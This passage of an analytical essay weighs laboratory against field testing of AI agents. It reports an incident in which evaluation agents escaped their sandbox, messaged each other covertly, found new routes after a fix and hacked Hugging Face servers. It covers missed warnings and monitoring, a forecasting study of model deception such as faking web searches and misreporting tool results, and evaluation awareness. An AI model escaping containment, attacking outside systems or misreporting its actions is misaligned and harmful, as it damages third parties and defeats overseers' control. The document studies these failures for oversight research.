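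It would also have removed the most informative part of the test. A task that no model has solved may be impossible or merely hard, and the investigators point out that it is not always easy to tell which. A developer running ExploitGym wants to know when a model first solves a hard one. The critic's argument works better for stronger containment, which would have avoided this dilemma. But as with Replit's database, someone could have justified stronger containment without testing how the agents would behave.

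### The signals inside OpenAI

OpenAI knew more than the public did. Its technical report includes a timeline of what agents did in the weeks before the attack and, in some cases, which staff members noticed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a message asking others for a missing file | OpenAI mentions nobody |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both |
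| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Heavy use by agents had made an internal service crash | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control, and they shut the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | Staff had fixed the weakness they knew about |
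| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in until 20 July |

OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin (2026) went further in the title *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, since OpenAI had not claimed that the breach could have been prevented. According to the article's summary, OpenAI saw the escapes in late May and let the evaluation run, but OpenAI dates the advice not to stop a run to 27 June. Combining the May sighting and the June decision into one event makes OpenAI's conduct look much worse.

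If staff had stopped the run on 27 June and made the same kind of repair they made in July, they might only have delayed the attack. OpenAI paused evaluations after the discovery on 5 July, rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness and restarted two days later. Within a day, the agents were back on the internet through a different weakness. To prevent the attack, someone probably had to recognise that the agents' behaviour was the problem and that they would look for other routes if one was closed.

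Some people at the company had that information, since the team in May had seen the message board and responders had recognised it in June. But OpenAI says that its existence and importance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, say the company missed several chances to spot the activity. That slightly understates the failure in May and June, when staff did spot it. Either the people who could act on it were not told, or they were told and were not alarmed.

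Other signs existed only in logs that nobody had examined for this purpose. After the attack, OpenAI searched the records of the training runs that had produced the main model involved. It found that cheating and attempts to probe parts of the computer system unrelated to the task had both increased during training. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about level, but the more serious kind rose sharply. In some cases training had rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI says that before the search it had used hindsight to improve its detection of these behaviours. The results therefore show that the evidence was in the logs, but not that the tools OpenAI had in June would have found it.

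*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees emailed senior executives months before the attack to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Because they wrote before the attack, their warning does not depend on hindsight. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, who remain anonymous.

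The emails were written before the attack, so knowledge of it cannot have influenced them. They were also about the right problem, since OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done. They did not predict an attack, and a large company receives internal warnings about many things that never go wrong. But executives could have acted on this warning without predicting a specific failure, by having someone watch the tests. If the newspaper's account is accurate, the emails are the strongest evidence that the premise of response failed because of a choice rather than an oversight.

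### Telling a faint signal from a neglected one

A signal looks clearer once its meaning is known, partly because accounts of the event leave out the signals that meant nothing. Suppose that security staff handle 200 alerts a year like the one on 27 June, and that one of them precedes a serious attack. When an alert arrives, it has a 0.5% chance of being that one. A reader of the incident report sees the alert followed by the attack, but not the other 199 alerts, which led to nothing and so were not written up.

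An outsider would therefore first want to know how many similar alerts there were. OpenAI's account of the June alert does not include that number. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for investigators to be able to search training data for how often similar incidents had occurred, which would provide part of the answer. The July investigation could not provide it because the agreed scope excluded both the wider pattern of incidents and OpenAI's response to them.

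Even a count would not settle whether staff should have acted, because that also depends on costs. Let p be the chance that an alert precedes an attack, e the chance that a pause would prevent it, L the loss from an attack and c the cost of a pause. Pausing is worthwhile if

p × e × L > c.

If p is 0.5%, L is $50 million and c is $50,000 (all invented figures), a pause that always works saves $250,000 on average, well above its cost. A pause that works only one time in ten saves $25,000 on average, which is less than its cost. So staff can be wrong to ignore a faint signal, and they can be right to ignore a clearer one if the only available response would achieve little. A value of e this low is plausible, since the pause of 5 to 7 July failed to prevent the attack.

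By the time staff made their decision about the 27 June alert, responders had investigated it and knew that agents in an evaluation were communicating and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. The fair comparison is with other cases in which responders had confirmed something similar, which were probably far rarer than raw alerts. The discovery on 5 July left even less doubt. It was clear by then that the agents were breaking rules, and the remaining uncertainty was about what they would do next.

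Several kinds of record would help to show whether staff neglected the signal:

- the reasons that on-call staff wrote down for letting the run continue
- the rules in force that day on when to stop an evaluation
- a list of who received the findings from May and June
- earlier cases in which staff did stop a run, and what had prompted them

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning, and without it an outsider can't distinguish a careful decision that turned out badly from a careless one. OpenAI is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who may halt a run. Under its new procedure, teams that receive a serious alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This suggests that the rules were vaguer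 in June, which would help explain the decision but make the company's preparation harder to defend.

To show what better monitoring would have done, OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But this was another test by people who knew what to look for, because the company had studied the attack while improving the monitors. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result.

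An event in September is better evidence. During training, a model reached the live internet through an error in OpenAI's network setup. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Nobody could have tuned the system to that event in advance. But it is a single success, reported by the developer, and OpenAI had been watching for that kind of escape since July. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity its first filter classifies as harmless for closer review, because it is still checking whether the filter detects forms of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

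### Failures that begin inside an evaluation

The attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify as either a laboratory find or a field failure. OpenAI designed the run as a controlled evaluation, with fixed tasks, an automatic scorer and a sandbox, but the harm occurred on another company's live systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* lists the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers whose agents left a test environment. Putting all these cases in one category could shift the balance between laboratory and field in any count of serious failures in 2026.

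A critic of open-world experiments can claim the agents' misbehaviour as a laboratory find, since it arose in a benchmark and the logs recorded both their actions and their reasoning. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the company learned about its behaviour without exposing customers to it. It was also not unusual for a test of ability to reveal something else. METR found the 18 incidents from its own evaluations by reviewing how agents had reached their answers in tests of what models could do.

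The critic can also argue that ordinary use would rarely have produced this failure. The agents knew that a scorer would judge them, and this shaped almost everything they did. After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public product's software and standing instructions. It calls some of these experiments preliminary, and it has an obvious interest in the result. But if the finding is right, the laboratory produced a failure that customers would probably have met far less often.

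The opposing case starts with ExploitGym's score, which counts correct answers and so could not have revealed the attack on another company. An agent that submitted a generated answer would have counted as a success, and one that joined the attack and submitted nothing would have counted as an ordinary failure. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were safe. The first public report therefore came from a company whose working systems had been attacked, which fits the definition of a field failure.

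The run also stopped resembling a controlled evaluation as it went on. Of the five features that Kapoor and colleagues use to separate the two kinds of study, the run kept the large set of tasks and the absence of human help. But the agents were using live services, many of them worked for days, and people could understand what had happened only by reading logs. The run would also be hard to repeat, because OpenAI has locked away the main model, so even the investigators could not run it, and the company's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

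The episode is best divided at the point where the agents left the sandbox. The cheating and the messages inside the sandbox were laboratory findings, and staff had seen some of them by late May. The break-in was a field failure. Divided this way, the episode supports the critic's point about appearance, because the agents misbehaved even in an artificial setting, and it is a clear example of a test whose warning did not lead to an adequate response. The division also avoids crediting the laboratory with discovering a break-in that the victim reported first.

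Such incidents weaken the argument that controlled tests spare people outside the experiment. That is true only if the sandbox contains the agent, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee this with current systems. The risk is greatest in tests of dangerous abilities, because developers switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. The agents in the AI Village sent strangers unwanted emails, while the agents in OpenAI's benchmark ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. A comparison of the two methods should therefore count the expected harm from escapes as a drawback of controlled tests, at least for models that are good at hacking.

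## A forecast of failures made without sight of the outcome

Most of the judgments about agent failures examined so far came from people who already knew what had gone wrong. Researchers at OpenAI instead recorded predictions of how often a new model would misbehave, then counted how often it did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a forecast for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The forecast was outcome-blinded because the researchers fixed their final predictions after the model was in use but before they looked at the data on its behaviour.

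The study is mainly about ChatGPT conversations, not agents, but it still bears on the laboratory claim. A tester usually has to choose what to test by imagining the situation in which a model will go wrong, whereas these researchers took their situations from what users had already asked.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
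2. Remove the old model's reply and everything after it, and let the new model answer instead.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour, count how often it occurs in the new answers, and freeze that rate as the prediction.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

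For example, if 20 of 200,000 simulated answers contain an invented search result, the prediction is 10 per 100,000. If the rate in real use turns out to be 15 per 100,000, the prediction is off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the study, gives 1.5 as the median error factor across all the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 of them came from GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hateful or sexual material, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

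Using the same graders before and after release keeps the comparison fair if they are a little too strict, because their strictness inflates both rates. But if they miss a subtle form of deception, they will miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate anyway.

### Calculator hacking, in hindsight and in advance

One of the 20 categories is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the releases they studied. They have two kinds of evidence about whether their method can predict calculator hacking.

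The researchers tested GPT-5.1 in retrospect. They simulated its release using conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5, ran the audit on the new model's answers, and concluded that it would have surfaced calculator hacking before release. They already knew about the failure when they claimed that a laboratory test would have caught it. Their claim is better supported than most of its kind because they ran the test, and the new model could produce the failure even if the old conversations didn't contain it. But they say little about how the auditor works, so a reader can't tell whether knowing about calculator hacking influenced its design. They call the result "limited positive evidence" because it rests on one relatively common behaviour.

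Their caution is missing from one sentence in OpenAI's post, which says the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". Elsewhere, the post uses the more careful "would have surfaced".

The researchers made their forecast for GPT-5.4 before they knew the outcome. They had already identified calculator hacking and had a grader for it, and their simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In 700,000 replies, that would mean about 246 cases instead of the predicted 12. Simply reusing the rate of 11.0 from GPT-5.2, the previous Thinking model (there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking), would have been closer, too low by a factor of 3.2.

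The GPT-5.4 forecast is the stricter test because the researchers could not adjust it once they knew the result. If an audit run in hindsight finds nothing, its designers can improve it and try again, and readers may see only the version that worked. Nothing suggests that Williams and colleagues did this, but it is impossible with a forecast fixed before the result is known.

The 21-fold error doesn't refute the claim about GPT-5.1, however. That claim concerns whether the method would discover a failure nobody had heard of, while the GPT-5.4 forecast was about how often a familiar one would occur. A method could be poor at estimating rates and still be good at discovery, since one striking example may be enough to alert a reader.

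The low forecast is still a reason to worry that auditors could miss new failures. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, a simulation of 200,000 replies at the predicted rate would have contained only three or four examples. An auditor that did not know what to look for could easily have missed them, even though the behaviour occurred in about one in every 2,800 real replies.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, so that neither the model nor the kind of conversation differed from real use, and the largest errors mostly remained. They estimate that the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold if the environment had been perfectly realistic. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation used different software from ChatGPT to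 generate replies, and they say they have since fixed this. The diagnosis is plausible, but they made it after seeing the results, so it needs to be confirmed with another blinded forecast.

### What changed between March and April

The researchers preregistered their forecast twice, and the main dates are these:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | They filed the first set of predictions |
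| 12–26 March | Users had the conversations that would serve as the test |
| 20 April | They filed new predictions after making the simulation more realistic |
| 21 April | They looked at the results for the first time |

The April filing changed the predicted rates. The categories, the two-week test period, the hypotheses, the scoring rule and the statistical tests stayed the same.

Williams and colleagues say they filed the first set before the release. But their test period began seven days after the release, and its dates point to a release on 5 March. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), has the same date. The one-day difference hardly matters, because nobody on 6 March could have known what users would see a week later.

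The change in April matters more. The model had been public for over six weeks by then, so the researchers could have formed an impression of it from colleagues or the news. That impression is unlikely to have revealed whether hateful replies occur 20 or 40 times in 100,000, and they say that nobody on the team had inspected the outcomes. The forecast was therefore blind, but it came too late for a developer deciding in early March whether to release the model.

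The system card includes estimates the developer made before release for 11 categories, using the same general method. Four of those categories later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more and also had an older test for comparison. Each cell in the table gives the rate per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2, then for GPT-5.4.

| Category | System card, March | Blinded forecast, April | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
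| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate | 27.1 → 20.1 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 7.9 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 → 22.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |

The April forecast got the direction right in all four cases, while the card did so in only one. The card also reported that the estimates made "very significant increases" in bad behaviour unlikely, but hateful replies then more than doubled. These figures may not be strictly comparable, since the card's rates for GPT-5.2 differ from the later rates and come without margins of error. OpenAI also called this use of the method a pilot. Even so, much of the forecast's apparent skill seems to depend on corrections that the researchers made after the release.

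### How good the forecast was

Williams and colleagues compared their predictions with two simpler ones. One came from Challenging Prompts, an older set of tests built from real messages that had made models misbehave. It covers only nine of the 20 categories. The other assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2.

The simulation's forecasts did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three successive releases, a harmful-content category covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the rise or fall in 12 of them, and the older tests, Challenging Prompts, did so in seven. But only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast, in which the simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every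 model had a perfect score and the tests could not predict any change.

A developer who sees a predicted rise before a release also cannot know whether the actual change will be large. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the older tests nine.

To compare the predicted rates themselves, the researchers used a score that penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the actual result. If K of N real replies show a behaviour and the predicted rate is p, the penalty per reply is

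−[(K/N) log p + (1 − K/N) log(1 − p)].

They averaged the difference in penalty across the categories. They then calculated the p-value, which is the probability of an average at least as favourable to the simulation if chance alone decided which method did better in each category. A low p-value favours the simulation.

| Predictions | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
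| Filed 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team made the corrections after seeing the results. They had made a programming error in the estimates based on Challenging Prompts, and had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Changes made after seeing the results are usually suspect because they help the researchers, but these made the simulation look worse. Williams and colleagues nevertheless say that nobody should call the p-value of 0.047 confirmatory, although it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

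There is some evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than the older tests. The study's primary hypothesis was that it also predicts them better than assuming that nothing will change, and this forecast provides no evidence for that.

That failure depends heavily on a few common behaviours, because errors on them count most in the score. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted 127.2 per 100,000 and the real rate was 322.3. This 2.5-fold error worsened its score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. It did best on lying about tools, which covers misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. The simulation predicted a rate of 198.2, and the real rate rose from 65.0 to 206.8, an increase that a forecast based on GPT-5.2's record would have missed.

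The researchers also note that the simulation was more accurate than GPT-5.2's rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favors the simulation, because choosing categories that changed a lot guarantees that a forecast of no change does badly in them. The simulation was closer in three of the nine more stable categories.

The reported correlation between predicted and actual rates across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies GPT-5.2's rates.

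The rate for a category often varied more from week to week within a single release than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' standing instructions. Some of the error may therefore also reflect which two weeks the researchers happened to choose.

### Whether the model could tell it was a test

The simulation has a clearer advantage in dealing with evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If so, testers need situations that look like ordinary use.

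Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use and 5.12% of the simulated ones. It seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

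This measures whether a model can recognise a test when someone asks it to, which isn't the same as thinking about the matter while working. For the latter, the researchers searched the model's written reasoning:

| Setting | Said it was being tested for alignment | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 61.9% |
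| Tests for cheating | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The 26.8% comes largely from one test of whether a model will sabotage safety research, which accounts for more than half the records. In 8 of the 15 tests for scheming, the model never mentioned being tested for alignment. Traditional tests therefore vary widely in how often they prompt such remarks, and a careful designer can probably avoid prompting them without using real conversations.

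In all of these comparisons, GPT-5.2 was replying in conversations it had originally taken part in. A newer model might notice something odd if an older one had written the earlier replies. The forecast is somewhat reassuring on this point, because the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would mention being in an evaluation in 2.7 replies per 100,000, and the rate in real use was 2.2.

### How far the method reaches agents

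The blinded forecast covers single replies in ChatGPT. The researchers left out Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), business accounts, outside developers' use of the models, and conversations with file attachments. They tried simulating several exchanges in a row but found no meaningful improvement. That is reassuring for chat, but it is weak evidence about long agent runs.

They did make one attempt with agents, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. An agent may call hundreds of tools in a single task. To avoid giving an unreleased model real ones, the researchers had another model imitate them, as in ToolEmu. The imitating model had four aids:

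- the record of what happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and responses
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything

To test the simulation's realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the simulation and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might spot the simulation more often.

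When GPT-5.4 repeated its own earlier tasks in this environment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. This was easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because an agent that repeats its earlier steps can receive the recorded responses. Those responses are less useful when a new model takes different steps, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. Williams and colleagues also made predictions for GPT-5.5 but did not compare them with its later behaviour, so this work has not yet produced a blinded forecast of agent failures.

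A simulated environment also contains only what its maker knows about or can invent. OpenAI's agent used a real weakness to get past its sandbox and enter the model-training contest described earlier. A simulation might have shown the agent trying to get out, but its success would have depended on what the model simulating the environment made up. OpenAI reported that failure five weeks after publishing this method, but did not say whether the evaluations that missed it included a simulation.

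Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have repeated the study, and outsiders can't repeat it exactly because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll, who had both worked on the original study, tested a public substitute for those conversations in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They replayed roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use. This helps the critic, since it suggests that ordinary messages written long before the model existed were enough to bring out its new failure. But the researchers were again counting a behaviour they already knew about.

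The substitute did much worse in the six categories most relevant to agents, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. The average error they report across all the misalignment categories is 3.6-fold, so the 37-fold figure may reflect a few extreme cases. They attribute the weakness to WildChat's short conversations, which contain little of the tool use and long tasks typical of agents.

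Press coverage has been less cautious than the researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% accuracy on large changes and explains the limits on coding tasks and very rare failures. It omits the 21-fold error and the failure to beat the previous model's rates.

Even a perfectly realistic simulation can't reveal a failure that doesn't occur in its sample. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends other methods, such as deliberate attacks on the model, for rarer failures. The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their audit of real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in some 700,000 replies. The main evidence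 for this is that the audit caught calculator hacking, which the researchers already knew about. And because GPT-5.4 apparently did nothing new, there was no unknown failure to predict.

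## How to test the claim fairly

OpenAI's blinded forecast measured how well a laboratory can predict the rates of failures it already knows about, but the laboratory claim is mostly about failures nobody has seen yet. A fair test must therefore make testers commit themselves before such a failure appears, and its result must be able to count against either side.

### A matched trial

The most direct method is to have two teams study the same agent. A field team gives it a real job, such as running a shop for a month. A laboratory team gets the same model, software, job description and budget, but may use only controlled evaluations. The trial then has four steps:

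1. Before work begins, the organisers fix the agent's instructions and decide how alike two failures must be to count as the same.
2. The laboratory team files its findings, with a record of every test it ran, before the field run ends. Until then it sees nothing from the field.
3. An outsider rewrites all the findings in one format and removes any sign of which team they came from.
4. Judges who don't know the source of each finding decide which ones match.

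Both teams should tell their agents the same thing about how they will be judged. In the App Store run, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were evaluating it and would judge it on how much avoidable human help it needed. They suspect that this encouraged it to make up a phone number instead of asking for one. If only one team's agent were told this, the trial would partly compare instructions rather than methods.

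Suppose the laboratory team finds 30 failures, the field team finds 20, and the judges decide that 6 are on both lists. The laboratory team caught 6 of the 20 field failures, or 30%. With so few failures, the 95% interval (a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from roughly 15% to 52%. This would be strong evidence against the view that laboratories catch nearly everything, but it would not show whether they catch a sixth of field failures or half. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points on either side would take about 80 field failures. The calculation assumes the failures are unrelated. If several came from one bad entry in the agent's memory, the uncertainty would be greater.

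The rate also depends on how strictly the judges define a match. They might find 12 matches, a rate of 60%, if they count any two cases of made-up information as the same failure, but only 3, a rate of 15%, if they require the same kind of information and the same kind of victim. The organisers therefore have to set the rule first. Two judges should also work separately, so that readers can see how often they disagree.

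To learn why the laboratory missed the other 14 failures, its team can try to reproduce them once both lists are final. Suppose it succeeds with nine. Then 15 of the 20 failures (75%) could appear in a laboratory test, and the team had found 6 of those 15 (40%) without help. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.40 gives the original 30%. The 75% measures how often a failure could appear in a test, and the 40% measures how often the team chose a test that revealed it.

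A second field team would make the result easier to interpret. Agents vary so much from run to run that another month in the shop might repeat only seven of the first 20 failures. Catching six in the laboratory would then be nearly as good as repeating the field experiment. If the second field run repeated 18, six would be a poor result.

A laboratory team that knows it is in a trial will probably try harder than a developer's staff in the week before a release. The trial can therefore show what laboratories are able to find, but not what developers would have found, and it does not test the premise of response. The field team's list will also be incomplete, because reviewers miss things in long logs. The 24 failures that only the laboratory found are hard to interpret, because some may be real dangers that did not appear in the field run because it was too short, and others may occur only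 in a sandbox.

Each team's reported spending has to include tests that found nothing, staff time and the cost of reading logs. Preparing the computer, accounts and logging for the App Store run took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model use. Suppose each team in the trial spends $20,000. The laboratory team paid $667 for each of its 30 failures, but $3,333 for each of the six that also occurred in the field. A critic of field experiments would prefer to quote the lower figure and a defender the higher one, so the organisers should publish both.

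They should also report harm to outsiders, such as unwanted messages, damaged data and the time strangers spent dealing with these problems. They should list this harm separately rather than convert it into dollars, because any price would be arbitrary. The laboratory team should report it too, since its agents may escape.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between the two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many failures exist. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂, of which m have marks. The estimated population is

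N = (n₁ × n₂) / m.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains how software engineers apply this method to defects, with inspectors in place of trapping days. In the matched trial, the method estimates a total of 30 × 20 / 6 = 100 failures. The two teams found 44 different failures between them, so both would have missed about 56.

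This formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to catch. Neither assumption is likely to hold for agents. Suppose there are 200 failures, and each team has a 50% chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 160 hard ones. On average, each team finds 28 failures, and the two teams have 10.4 in common, mostly easy ones, so the formula gives about 75 instead of 200.

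Briand and colleagues compared such estimates with data from real inspections and found that they tended to be too low. The estimates were also rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors, and a trial with one team of each kind has only two. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also attributes the underestimates to assumptions that software work does not fully meet.

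Comparing laboratory and field results can also greatly overestimate the number of failures, because the two methods may find different kinds. Suppose 50 failures appear within one conversation and another 50 appear only after weeks of work. The laboratory finds 30 of the early failures and none of the late ones. The field team finds 20 late failures and 5 early ones, 3 of which the laboratory also found. The formula gives 30 × 25 / 3 = 250, although only 100 failures exist. The estimate of 100 in the main example therefore shouldn't be treated even as a minimum.

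Adding teams helps, and Briand and colleagues recommend a version of the method that allows for some defects being harder to detect than others. But adding teams won't reveal failures that all the teams' methods miss. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses a related estimate, cautions that the estimate covers only what the same sampling process has yet to draw. Ten laboratory teams that never ran an agent for more than an hour might agree closely and still have no idea how many failures take a week to develop. Every team could also miss very rare failures that would appear in use, where, as Jones and colleagues point out, models answer billions of queries a day.

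### A trial with nurses

Researchers who study how people use mobile devices have run similar comparisons. In *Is It Worth the Hassle?*, Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues (2004) tested a handheld patient-record system with twelve nurses. Six used it in a laboratory furnished as part of a hospital ward, with students playing the patients. The other six used it on a real ward during their morning work.

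The laboratory sessions revealed 36 usability problems and the hospital sessions 23, with 22 in common. The laboratory sessions therefore caught 96% of the field problems, including all but one of those the researchers rated serious or critical. They took 34 hours of staff time, compared with 65 for the hospital sessions.

The researchers had taken the laboratory's tasks from an earlier field study on a hospital ward, so this result is less impressive for the laboratory than it looks. The laboratory team already knew what nurses do in the morning, and the 34 hours apparently leave out the work of learning it. An AI laboratory that builds its tests from published agent failures has the same advantage. That is a good way to design tests, but the trial should report the advantage and count the earlier work.

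The count of shared problems also did not show a large difference in how often they occurred. The system changed what it displayed when a nurse walked into another room, which confused all six nurses in the hospital but only one in the laboratory. This counted as a shared problem, yet a developer with only the laboratory results might have thought it minor. A trial with agents should therefore compare failure rates as well as lists of problems.

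The only problem found just in the hospital was that nurses were unsure whether the system had saved their data, which the researchers connect with the danger of making mistakes in real care. None of the nurses in the hospital sessions used the note-taking feature, so those sessions did not test it. Kjeldskov and colleagues could not tell how many of the 14 problems found only in the laboratory would have troubled nurses at work.

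The question was still open ten years later. *Was it Worth the Hassle?* (Kjeldskov and Skov, 2014) reviewed 16 papers that compared laboratory and field tests of mobile systems. Some found much the same problems in both settings and others found more in the field, but nobody had tried to replicate the 2004 study. The papers also disagreed on what a field test was. One that declared the field "worth the hassle" had used a simulated setting much like the 2004 laboratory. The same dispute could easily arise over AI agents, as the run in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face shows.

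It is unclear whether anyone has run a matched trial on open-world agents. Project Vend, the AI Village, *Agents of Chaos* and the App Store run were not matched trials, and the main text of Kapoor and colleagues' survey of open-world experiments mentions none. Project Vend came fairly close, because Andon Labs had tested agents in a simulated business before it helped run the real one. But the simulation used an earlier version of the model, and Andon Labs had not designed it to be compared with a real business.

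### Comparing foresight with hindsight

A cheaper experiment would measure how much knowing about a failure changes evaluators' judgments. It adapts the method that Slovic and Fischhoff used for research results. The organisers randomly assign evaluators to two groups. The foresight group reads about the agent, its tools and its job, and ranks the 20 tests it would run first. The hindsight group reads the same description and an account of the failure, then says whether a test for that failure would have been among its first 20.

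Suppose each group has 60 people. In the foresight group, 12 people (20%) list a test that would have exposed the failure. In the hindsight group, 36 people (60%) say they would have run one. The gap is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 56.

Part of that gap may come from the questions, because recognising a good idea is easier than thinking of it. To separate the two effects, the organisers can show the test to 60 more people without mentioning any failure and ask whether it would have been among their first 20. If 35% say yes, seeing the idea accounts for 15 points of the gap and knowing the outcome for the other 25. Only those 25 points are hindsight bias in the strict sense, but a critic who has read an incident report has both seen the idea and learned the outcome.

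Some evaluators may call every failure obvious. To detect this, the organisers can describe ten failures to the hindsight group, five of them invented, and reveal the deception afterwards. Each evaluator's score is the percentage of real failures for which they claim to have had a test in mind, minus the same percentage for invented failures. Someone who makes the claim for 90% of both scores zero, and someone who makes it for 60% of the real failures and 20% of the invented ones scores 40 points.

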